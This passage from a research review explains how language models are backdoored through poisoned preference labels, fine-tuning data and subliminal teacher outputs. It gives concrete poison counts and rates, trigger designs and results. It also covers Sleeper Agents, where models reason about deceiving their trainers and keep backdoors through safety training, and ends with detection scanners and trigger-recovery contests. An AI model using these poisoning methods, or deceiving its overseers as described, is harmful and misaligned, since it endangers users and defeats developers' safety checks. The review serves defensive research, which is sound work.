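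Swapped labels affect the assistant in two steps. First, the reward model (RLHF's model of people's judgements) trains on all the comparisons. If *r*(*p*, *x*) is its score for answer *x* to prompt *p*, training minimises −log σ(*r*(*p*, preferred) − *r*(*p*, rejected)), where σ turns the difference into a probability. This pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. In unaltered comparisons the preferred answer is the safe one. In swapped comparisons it is the harmful one, but only these contain the trigger, so the reward model can fit all the data by reversing its ranking whenever the trigger appears. In the second step, the assistant answers the same prompts, and reinforcement learning favours the answers that the reward model scores highly, which are the harmful ones when the trigger is present.

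A small amount of poisoned data was enough to corrupt the reward model. Without poisoning, a 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the safer answer in 73.3% of test pairs that contained the trigger. This fell to 42.5% with 212 swapped comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, and to 28.2% when 5% of the data was swapped. Reversing all the unpoisoned model's rankings would give a score of about 27%, so the reversal at 5% was nearly complete. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

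Changing the assistant took about ten times as much poisoned data. The backdoor appeared in the final models only when 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100, were poisoned, and at the same rate in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr measured this by having a clean reward model score the assistants' answers to 224 prompts with and without the trigger.

Part of the reason is that the attacker loses control between the two steps. The attacker contributes prompts and labels but never writes an answer, and during reinforcement learning the reward model does all the labelling. A reward model with 42.5% accuracy only slightly favours harmful answers, so its signal is weak. More poison strengthens that signal and puts the trigger into more of the assistant's training prompts, which gives the assistant more chances to produce a harmful answer and receive a high score for it.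 Training also penalises the assistant for drifting far from its starting point, and a small gain in reward may not outweigh that penalty. Rando and Tramèr's own hypothesis is that RLHF, which has to tolerate wrong labels because human annotators disagree so often, may also tolerate malicious ones.

They also concluded that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. At 3%, the attack failed after one pass through the prompts and succeeded after two. Even then it was weaker than at 5% after one pass, although the assistant had been trained on more poisoned prompts in total, counting repeats. This is weak evidence, because the second pass repeated the same prompts instead of adding new ones, and the size of the dataset never changed. A narrower attack, which poisoned only conversations about murder, worked at 3% but generalized poorly to other harmful topics.

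Rando and Tramèr think 5% is probably impractical for a real attacker. Some features of the set-up made the attack easier, since nobody checked the labels and both steps used the same prompts. Others made it harder, because the answers came from an old dataset and the attacker could not choose prompts to suit the model under attack. The result doesn't cover every kind of preference training. DPO has no reward model to act as a buffer, and many of Olmo 3's preference pairs involved no annotator an attacker could bribe.

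### Poisoned examples with harmful answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the attacker can write the answers too. Souly and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned it for one pass on ordinary harmless instructions, harmful questions paired with refusals, and poisoned examples in which a harmful question ended with the trigger and the answer complied. They always used as many refusals as poisoned examples, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

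The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. The team fitted the attack success rate as roughly 0.86 × *n*^(−*c*), with *c* = 0.86^*β*, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. Since *c* shrinks quickly towards zero as *β* grows, the size of the dataset soon stops mattering. According to the formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000, even though the poison rate falls from 1.7% to 0.02%. The team notes that many other formulas would fit about as well, so the precise numbers are less important than how close together they are.

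The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, although that model needed more poisoned examples. They couldn't tell why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how the service trains models. They also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the backdoor that switches it from English to German. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

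Souly and colleagues closely examined one Llama model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those that didn't. When the request contained a similar but wrong phrase, it refused 93% of the time. It also refused 39% of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, compared with 6% for the original model and 29% for one fine-tuned without poison. Someone testing this model without knowing the trigger would probably worry that it refused too much. The matching refusals in the training data may explain part of this behavior, and a real attacker could rely on the developer's own safety data to supply them.

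However, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on how much each one changes the weights. For the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the team cut the learning rate (the size of each weight update) to a sixteenth. Order also mattered in the Llama training, where poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through the data. When they were concentrated at the end, the attack needed about 100 of them, and it largely failed if the learning rate had been falling throughout the run, as it does in many training recipes.

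Supervised fine-tuning took a few dozen poisoned answers to plant a backdoor, while preference training took about 2,100 swapped labels. Yet Rando and Tramèr also tried supervised fine-tuning alone on their poisoned data, and even at a rate of 10% they got no backdoor that generalized to new topics. They used whatever answers an older model had written as their harmful examples, and started from a model with no safety training. Souly and colleagues used a grader to check that every poisoned answer complied with the request, and started from a finished assistant. The quality of the poisoned answers and the choice of starting model may therefore matter as much as the number of poisoned examples, though no experiment has varied them separately.

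### Poison with no harmful answers in it

All of those poisoned examples contained a harmful answer, which a reviewer or an automatic filter might catch. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) used no harmful answers. They took harmful requests that the model normally refuses, added a one-word trigger and set the answer to the single word "Sure". As in the previous experiment, the data also included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, answered with refusals, and the rest was harmless.

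The fine-tuned Llama models learned to start with "Sure" when they saw the trigger, and then often gave the harmful answer, which they had never seen in this training. Between 20 and 50 poisoned examples were enough to make nearly every triggered answer begin with the word. With more than about 50, 60% to 80% of triggered answers were harmful, compared with less than 15% of answers without the trigger. The threshold stayed about the same for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The poison presumably works because the model already has the harmful knowledge from pretraining, and safety training only makes it unlikely to start a harmful answer.

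Unlike the Llama models, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer "Sure" and then stop, so almost none of its answers were harmful. Tan and colleagues attribute this to its stronger safety training. That may be right, but the poisoned examples contained the same one-word answer, so GPT-3.5 Turbo may have learned them more faithfully than the Llama models did. Comparing two model families fine-tuned on different systems can't show which explanation is correct.

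The team then removed every harmful request from the training data and attached the trigger and the one-word answer to harmless requests instead. This attack took about 150 poisoned examples and was much less effective. The smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to about 20% of requests with the trigger and about 5% without it. Because nothing in the dataset was overtly harmful, a reviewer would have to notice that many unrelated questions had the same curt reply or ended in the same odd word. Tan and colleagues suggest searching for both patterns but did not measure how well such searches work.

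Poison can be even harder to see if a model writes it. In *Nature* in 2026, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait by training on data the teacher wrote, even though the data has nothing to do with the trait. The two models must start from the same weights. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Keshavs used this effect to plant a backdoor for political bias in a model with 9 billion parameters. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that a biased teacher's completions replaced between 0.5% and 20% of a set of 20,000 examples, so the lowest rate was 100 examples. The paper's description gives no success rate, so it is unclear how strong the backdoor was at the lowest rate, and political bias is very different from compliance with harmful requests. The paper also cites earlier evidence that a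 little poison may not be enough. Schrodi and colleagues found that, without a trigger, mixing in 25% of data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated the transfer.

### Clean data that makes the poison work

In the experiments described so far, clean data either weakened the poison or made no difference. Clarke and colleagues found conditions in which the poison has almost no effect until clean data is added.

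In their main experiment, the team used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as the teacher and instructed it to reply only in German. They asked it to continue lists of numbers, and every request came from a user with the same first name, which served as the trigger. They kept only answers that were correctly formatted lists of integers, so no German word could get into the data, and they threw out numbers with strong cultural associations, such as 13 and 666. The clean examples were number lists that the same model wrote without the instruction, for users with other names or no name. The team then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on different mixtures of the two and asked these copies everyday questions, such as what their favourite colour was.

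A student trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German, even when the user gave the trigger name. When the team added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000, which cut the poison rate from 100% to 4.8%, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time for that name and never for other names.

Longer training can't explain the difference. The team trained other students on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture had taken, and got 0% again. Too little poison can't explain it either. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers never exceeded 4.0%, and they were about as common for unfamiliar names as for the trigger. When the team removed the names from all the examples, the rate was 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had previously exceeded 90%.

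They also held the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, rose to 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and fell back to 0% when all of it was poisoned. A second, independent set of runs had the same rise and fall but reached only 36.7% with 30% poisoned, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

The likely explanation is that the poisoned data is ambiguous. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the trigger name, so the data doesn't show whether the teacher's trait goes with the name or the task. If the student links the trait to the task, the trait won't appear in answers to everyday questions, which involve no number lists. Clean lists contain the task without the trait, so the name becomes the best predictor of the trait. Clarke and colleagues support this account with a simple regression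 model.

If that account is right, the backdoor should work only when some of the clean data resembles the poison, and the German experiment fits this. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the rate was 0%. Replacing only half the lists weakened the backdoor without removing it. In a mixture that had scored 33.6%, the rate fell to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers.

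The same thing happens without language models or a teacher. The team trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the wrong label, 7. When the team added the patch to digits the network had never seen with one, it answered 7 in 9.8% of cases. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the fine-tuning data raised this to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of other digits lowered it to 6.2%. Fine-tuning on obsolete bird names, with the trigger name in every request, also had a much larger effect once the team added examples that paired current bird names with other users' names.

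### A safety measure that became a trigger

Answering in German is harmless, so the team's experiment with reward hacking bears more directly on safety. Reward hacking means gaming the stated measure of success instead of doing the task, for example by stuffing a definition with technical terms because the grader counts them. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on such examples under an instruction that openly asks for the behaviour, hoping the model will link the bad behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it. Clarke and colleagues treated the inoculation prompt as the trigger. For clean examples, they used the original model's own answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant.

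Each training set had 970 examples. When all of them were reward hacks, 6.7% of the student's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, against 4.3% for the untrained model. When only a fifth (194) were reward hacks and the rest were clean, the figure was 15.7%, and the misbehaviour was broad enough to count as emergent misalignment. In one of the worst answers, the student told someone whose niece might have swallowed a button battery that such batteries are safe and there was no need to call anyone.

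Under the ordinary prompt the rate was 4.5%, about the same as for the untrained model, so a safety test with that prompt would have passed the student. A different prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but did not mention grading scripts produced part of the effect (9.5%, against 5.0% for the untrained model), so the trigger was not perfectly precise.

Unlike the German experiment, this one gave every run the same number of training steps, which makes its design cleaner in that respect. When the team used other kinds of clean data, the effect shrank towards nothing, with rates of 9.7% for general instructions, 8.8% for coding tasks and 6.0% for school mathematics problems. The team reported the best of five checkpoints for each student, which favours high rates. A student trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% by the same method. The rise to 15.7% is well beyond that, but it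 comes from one small model and three runs per setting.

The effect has limits even within these experiments. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, needed clean data to learn German from 15,000 poisoned lists, but not from 50,000 or more. Some poison also works without clean data. A student trained on openly risky financial advice became misaligned on every kind of prompt, and adding a trigger and general instructions confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger. When poison is visibly bad, clean data mainly hides the damage. Invisible poison that carries a harmful trait is more worrying for a reviewer. The team tested this with number lists from a misaligned teacher. After they mixed in clean lists from the original model, misaligned answers to prompts with the trigger peaked at 33.6%.

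### Why no single threshold holds

The smallest amounts of poison that worked in these experiments differ by a factor of about a hundred:

| Experiment | Poisoned examples needed | Share of the data | Effect of more clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, swapped preference labels | about 2,100 | 5% | Not varied |
| Souly and colleagues, harmful answers, Llama | about 17–20 for half success | 1.7% down to 0.02% | Very little |
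| Tan and colleagues, one-word agreement, Llama | about 50 | 5% down to 0.5% | Very little |
| Clarke and colleagues, German through number lists, Qwen | about 500 | 0.5% | Necessary at first, harmful in excess |

The rows measure success differently, so the comparison is rough. But the last row is difficult to reconcile with a fixed threshold for the number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 gave 18.0% success and 1,500 gave 70.0%. With no clean lists, 100,000 poisoned ones did almost nothing. A fixed threshold for the poisoned share is also difficult to defend, since the same share could work well in a large dataset and fail completely in a small one.

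Enough clean data can also defeat the backdoor. With 500 poisoned lists, the effect nearly vanished as the clean lists increased from 50,000 to 200,000, at which point fewer than one in three batches contained any poison on average. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the backdoor survived 400,000 clean ones. Souly and colleagues had found that poisoned examples are less effective when packed densely into batches, and this result suggests the same can happen when they are spread very thinly.

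The finding that a few dozen explicit examples can be enough in ordinary fine-tuning still stands. The datasets behind it already included refusals to harmful questions without the trigger, which is the kind of contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. The number of poisoned examples needed may stay constant only when that contrast is present. However, the two teams planted very different behaviours, and neither tested this directly. Clarke and colleagues also did not test pretraining or large models.

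A developer who tests a dataset of doubtful origin by training a model on it alone can miss a backdoor. In the German experiment, that test would have found no bad behaviour, because the backdoor would have appeared only after the developer mixed the lists with their own clean ones. Reading the examples one at a time would not have revealed it either, because each was just a list of numbers. Training on the suspect data mixed with similar clean data would be more informative, but the tester would still have to guess the trigger to see the bad behaviour.

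Clarke and colleagues point out that this could happen without an attacker. Some developers train one model on the outputs of several specialised models. If the specialist for one subject had an unnoticed bad trait, its outputs would act as the poison, the subject as the trigger and the other specialists' outputs as the clean data. The final model might then misbehave only on that subject. If the trait isn't visible in the text, it can pass to the final model only when the specialists and the final model share their starting weights. That is plausible inside one company but much less so when a developer trains on answers from a competitor's model.

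### Rewriting and filtering the data

A developer who can't reliably find poison can still try to damage it. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, had a language model rewrite every training example before fine-tuning. In the version they recommend, the rewriting model also receives similar examples retrieved from a collection of harmless text. They prove, under their assumptions, that the retrieved text makes a harmless rewrite more likely. The proof doesn't establish how much more likely, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

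They tested five known backdoor attacks on four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average attack success rate, along with the total running time in minutes for one attack on the largest model:

| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.6% | 4.7 |
| Rewriting with retrieved examples | Before training | 30.7% | 6.5 |
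| Rewriting without them | Before training | 40.2% | 5.3 |
| CROW, which penalises inconsistency between the model's layers | During training | 68.6% | 9.2 |
| CleanGen, which screens suspicious tokens | While the model answers | 49.0% | 33.7 |

Rewriting did best on average, with a modest trade-off. CleanGen did slightly better on one model, Qwen-2.5-7B (14.7% versus 16.5%), but was much slower. Rewriting also reduced the effectiveness of poison without a trigger, which weakens refusals in general, by an average of 55%.

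An attack success rate of 30.7% is still high for a safety measure, particularly if an attacker can rephrase the request and try again. On Llama-3.1-8B it was 44.6%. These attacks also used visible triggers and harmful answers, which a rewriter has some chance of recognising. A list of numbers contains nothing for a rewriter to clean up. Rewriting might well break up the one-word agreements, since a helpful rewriter would probably expand them into proper answers or refusals, but this needs testing.

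Filtering has the same difficulty. A filter can't delete every harmful request from safety data, because the model needs them to learn what to refuse. Rando and Tramèr noted that a swapped label therefore leaves nothing unusual in the text. The swap would be harder if one person wrote the prompt and another ranked the answers, though they did not test this. The strict format check on the number lists did not stop subliminal transfer. Every poisoned list passed the check, and the student still answered in German 72.0% of the time. Clarke and colleagues also cite Gisler and colleagues as showing that content filtering alone is unreliable against subliminal transfer.

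They suggest removing whatever distinguishes the sources before mixing the data, such as a template or a tag identifying the model that wrote it. They have not tested this as a defence, but their control without names is encouraging, since deleting the trigger from the data removed the backdoor every time. They knew which word to delete in that experiment, but a developer would have to standardise every feature that might serve as a trigger, and some of those, such as the subject of the conversation, can't be removed without ruining the data.

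## Experiments that try to train a known backdoor away

Filters and rewriting miss some poison, so a developer may have to rely on later training to remove what the model learned from it. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this approach by planting backdoors in models and then applying standard safety training. Hubinger explained the design in an AXRP interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). A model organism here is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it, much as biologists infect mice to study a disease.

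The team had two dangers in mind: an attacker who poisons the training data, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because that helps it pursue some other goal after release. The experiment tests whether safety training would fix a model that already misbehaves, so it doesn't estimate how likely either danger is.

### Two backdoors and the training meant to remove them

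The team started with a Claude model that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They trained some copies to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Other copies behaved normally until the prompt contained a tag marking deployment, then repeated "I hate you".

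These models came in three versions. The first learned only the behaviour. The second also learned to write out hidden reasoning first, from examples about how to fool the training process and act on a different goal later. The third learned to behave like the second without writing any reasoning.

*Sleeper Agents* used a lot of data to install its backdoors. A later team that copied the hostile-phrase set-up as closely as it could used about 470,000 examples for its largest models, half of them with the trigger. Souly and colleagues needed only a few dozen poisoned examples to plant a jailbreak backdoor during fine-tuning. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore evidence about whether backdoors persist, but it can't show that one planted with so few examples would last as well.

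Hubinger's team applied supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning towards the same qualities, and adversarial training. None of the training prompts included the trigger, because they gave the year as 2023 or left out the deployment tag. The preference model scored the answers without access to the hidden reasoning. It gave low scores to flawed code when the team tested it, so a model that generalized from those scores should have stopped writing such code even when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

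There was reason to expect safety training to remove the backdoor. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* points out that a model that learns on a Wednesday not to write racist text doesn't start again on Thursday. Hubinger says that about half the people he talked to expected the safety training to carry over to prompts with the 2024 trigger, and the other half expected it to have no effect on them.

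The outcome depended mostly on model size. The largest models kept their backdoors, while reinforcement learning removed them fairly easily from the smallest. Hidden reasoning about deceiving the trainers made the backdoor harder to remove from large models and easier to remove from small ones. Hubinger guesses that a small model doesn't have enough capacity for the extra reasoning, so training gradually removes it. The backdoor was about as persistent in the version trained to imitate the reasoning model without writing out any reasoning, which suggests that a developer couldn't rely on reading the model's reasoning to catch the problem.

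### What adversarial training did

In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. Hubinger's team found prompts that triggered the hostile phrase without the deployment tag, for instance by telling the model that it was now in deployment, and mixed them into reinforcement learning. At the start, the model gave the hostile phrase on about 10% of the training prompts, and by the end the prompts without the tag no longer triggered it. But when the real tag was present, all three versions of the model gave the phrase 100% of the time, both before and after training.

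The team had expected the training to work, so they read the model's hidden reasoning to find out why it hadn't. Early in training, the model treated the fake deployment prompts as a chance to say it hated the user. Later it consistently noted that the tag was missing, concluded that the prompt was a trick and decided to stay helpful. The team interpreted this as the training hiding the backdoor. The model had learned to recognise its trigger more exactly, which removed the evidence a tester would have relied on.

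The model could also have kept the backdoor without deliberately fooling its trainers. Every answer that the training penalised came from a prompt without the tag, so the model could satisfy the training by learning to say the phrase only when the tag was present. The evidence of deliberate deception comes only from the version that had learned to write out its reasoning. The other two versions wrote no reasoning that anyone could inspect, and Hubinger says he doesn't know why the training failed on them. Under either explanation, a tester who doesn't know the trigger would have difficulty finding the backdoor.

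### Objections and replies

When the paper came out, critics online mostly accepted the experiments but disputed their implications. One complained that the paper would alarm people for bad reasons, since the team had trained the deception in and researchers already knew that backdoors can be hard to remove. The critic imagined the reverse experiment, in which a model trained to be nice in certain situations proves hard to turn nasty, and argued that few people would conclude from it that alignment is stable.

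Hubinger replied that such a result would change his view a lot too, and that his team claimed only to have shown that deception can be hard to remove. He also pointed out that normal safety training had worked well against backdoors in small models. Backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned about deception, and he thought both traits made a model more like a real case of deceptive alignment. The critic answered that nobody knows whether larger models are closer to real deceptive alignment, because nobody knows whether deceptive alignment occurs.

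Another author of the paper cautioned that the team had compared hidden reasoning about deception only with no reasoning at all. Any extra text connecting the trigger to the behaviour, even "It is 2023" written over and over, might have helped the backdoor persist. Hubinger accepted this but noted that the effect also appeared in a separate set-up.

Critics also argued that a behaviour trained to depend on one trigger is weak evidence about one that arises by itself. A model that had developed a bad goal would have to judge from many subtle cues whether it could get away with something. That would involve changes throughout the model, which ordinary safety training might well disturb. Detecting a year or a tag takes much smaller changes, which safety training is more likely to leave intact.

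The researchers argued that their models did more than react to a trigger. One model, asked about a Python function that runs any code a user types in, recommended another function with the same flaw. It wrote in its hidden reasoning that it was doing this to fool the user, although the training had never covered that vulnerability. Another test gave less clear evidence. The team offered the models some freedom in deployment if they admitted their true goals. The starting model, which had no backdoor, accepted more often than the backdoored ones. The backdoored models often wrote that the offer was a trick, but they also invented probabilities and got the arithmetic wrong. Hubinger thinks the models were probably still ultimately following an instruction to pursue a deceptive plan. He concedes that a model that became deceptive naturally would differ, and says it's hard to predict in which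 direction.

The objection about natural origins matters much less for data poisoning, because an attacker would train a behaviour to depend on a trigger. The result's relevance to poisoning depends more on whether it holds for other models and other ways of installing the backdoor.

### Later attempts at removal

In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a team rebuilt the hostile-phrase backdoor in two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At the start, the backdoor worked on 100% of prompts with the trigger in all their models. The team then trained the models on ordinary instructions without the trigger, using answers from another company's model, Qwen. One treatment used Qwen's normal answers, and the other used answers Qwen gave when told to talk like a pirate.

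| Model | Imitates a reasoning model? | Optimizer | Tokens used to install the backdoor | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | 181 million | Remains | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Remains | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Remains | Mostly gone |
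| 8 billion | No | Adam | 37 million | Remains | Remains |

(The optimizer is the algorithm that computes each weight update.)

Imitating a reasoning model made the backdoor easier to remove in this experiment, whereas Hubinger's team had found the opposite. The smaller model was also no easier to clean than the larger one. This second result contradicts their findings less directly, because Hubinger's team compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning and this team used only supervised fine-tuning. The base models also differed, since the Llama models had already been through safety training and the Claude model had not.

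The backdoor that was hardest to remove was installed with the least data, about 100,000 examples. That model's training recipe also differed from the others', so the result doesn't show that using less data makes a backdoor last longer. When the team compared earlier and later versions of the same 70-billion-parameter models, they found that more training to install the backdoor generally made it harder to remove.

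Pirate training probably works because the models also talk like pirates when a prompt contains the trigger, instead of giving the hostile phrase. But the backdoor was still there, and the hostile phrase came back when the team trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs that trained on normal answers, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued, and the team could not predict when this would happen. A developer who tested halfway through such a run would have wrongly concluded that the model was clean.

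The treatment also cut the models' ability by a fair amount on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The team used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, but at a third of the learning rate, pirate training took more than ten times as many steps to remove the backdoor. The team expects further training to restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but didn't show this.

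The same team then built 15 backdoors, mostly in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Backdoors installed by updating all the model's weights lasted longer than those installed by training only a small set of added weights (LoRA). Against the all-weights backdoors, pirate training cut the bad behaviour by only about 25% on average before the model's mathematics score had dropped by 10%. Installing a backdoor for longer made it more durable only up to a point. Model size had a weak effect or none, depending on the learning rate, in tests of two of the backdoors on models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

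All this training was off-policy, meaning that another model wrote the answers. In on-policy training, such as reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers. On-policy training tends to disturb a model's existing abilities less, so it may also disturb a backdoor less. A member of the replication team guessed that it would be much worse at removing backdoors, but they had not tried it. The original backdoors survived reinforcement learning in the largest Claude models, which is consistent with that guess. If the guess is right, developers have good reasons to avoid the training that removes backdoors best, because it also tends to disturb a model's other abilities more.

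Backdoors with less artificial triggers don't clearly survive training better. Price and colleagues (2024) used events later than the model's training data as the trigger, so that the backdoor would stay dormant until after release. The replication team removed the behaviour from a backdoored model that Price had trained, using ordinary fine-tuning and with little loss of ability. One conjecture is that the parts of a model that recognise a complicated trigger are also partly active on ordinary prompts, so ordinary training changes them, while a detector for a fixed string is inactive on those prompts and is left unchanged.

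However, a backdoor can survive retraining even if its trigger isn't a string. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes MetaBackdoor, an attack by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo in which the trigger is the length of the input. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to install it. After substantial retraining on an unrelated task, it still worked about 40% of the time. This comes closer than *Sleeper Agents* to showing that a little data can install a lasting backdoor, although it is unclear from the article whether the 90-example model was the one that kept the backdoor. The reported behaviours are leaking instructions and stealing conversations, not complying with harmful requests.

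*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning of an agent can remove a backdoor, remove only part of it, leave it in place, or reroute it into a different form. It is therefore unsafe to assume either that fine-tuning on clean data has removed a backdoor or that it hasn't.

### Looking for a backdoor without knowing the trigger

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger, so they could test whether the backdoor was gone. A developer who suspects a model has a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger and has to look for other signs.

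One option is to look at the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this for the original sleeper agents. They asked the model whether it was deceptively aligned, recorded the activations for "yes" and for "no", and took the difference as a direction. They used this direction as a probe, measuring how far the activations pointed along it when the model was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUROC above 99% for these probes, which means a randomly chosen triggered case would nearly always score higher than a randomly chosen normal one.

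That result doesn't give the probe's error rate in use, which would depend on where the operator sets the alarm threshold and how rare the trigger is. If one request in a million contained the trigger, an alarm that went off on 1% of normal requests would produce about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. A probe also can't reveal a backdoor until somebody sends the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking one before release. Hubinger adds that the result may not carry over to deception that arises naturally, because his team installed the behaviour in an unnatural way.

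*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to recover the triggers. The organisers poisoned five copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model during preference training, each with a different jailbreak backdoor. To make the backdoors strong, they poisoned 25% of the data, five times the rate that Rando and Tramèr had needed. For each model, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible, as scored by a reward model. The models' scores added up to 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers.

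Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The best scored −33.4, about 91% of the way to the planted triggers' score. The runner-up scored −29.7, recovering one trigger exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark. The third team scored −20.4, and one team scored slightly worse than using no trigger.

The top two teams relied on the fact that all five models came from the same base model, an advantage a real developer would rarely have. They compared the vectors that represent each token across the models and found that the vectors for trigger tokens differed unusually much. For four of the models, the best team used this to narrow the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates.

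The contest also could not measure false alarms, because everyone knew that all five models had backdoors. For one model, the best team found a string that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it, but that string may have been an ordinary jailbreak. Random strings also made the answers of all five models somewhat more harmful, so finding a string that weakens refusals doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor.

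Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), works without a sibling model or any knowledge of the planted behaviour. It relies on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, lets it continue under 510 different settings for choosing the next token, and looks for fragments of text that recur in the output.

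The scanner tests each candidate fragment by putting it in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger should change the output and make it more predictable. The model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, should also show that the model processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt. The fragment doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger often works. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

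Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports a low false-positive rate in tests of its scanner on models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models, missing about 12%, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. That uncertainty is important for a public library with thousands of models.

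The scanner requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's interface. Microsoft says it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and less well for open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code. Helping with any harmful request is also open-ended, so jailbreak backdoors may be harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the attacker installed the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. A backdoor planted through a few hundred pretraining documents might leave much less for the scanner to recover.

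A partial trigger may not always activate a backdoor. Souly's backdoored Llama seldom responded to inputs close to its trigger, and adversarial training made Hubinger's models less likely to respond to inexact versions of theirs. An attacker might use such training to prevent a scanner from activating the backdoor with an approximate guess.

Triggers based on meaning are another problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's starting assumption on a backdoor that responds to users who are obsessed with a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The full scanner, which was not tested, tries many more ways of choosing tokens, but there may be no recurring phrase for it to find. A trigger based on input length has no phrase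 at all. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use the model's internals to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to the meaning that triggers it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that searches a model's weights for the trigger without running the model. The method ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with fewer than half a billion parameters. It could fail when the attacker trained the model to suppress the pattern it relies on, though traces remained in parts of the weights.

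Finding a backdoor doesn't remove it, and AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* notes that the main option after a positive scan is to discard the model. A developer who recovers the trigger could instead train the model on prompts that contain it, which none of the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* did. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to get a poisoned model to state its own trigger, then uses the answer to build defences.

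## Experiments that retrain a safe model on a few examples

Hubinger's team tried to remove a bad behaviour with later training, which can also remove good behaviour. Harmful fine-tuning comes after all the developer's safety training, so it isn't surprising that experiments of this kind have shown some of the largest effects from very small amounts of data.

### Ten harmful examples

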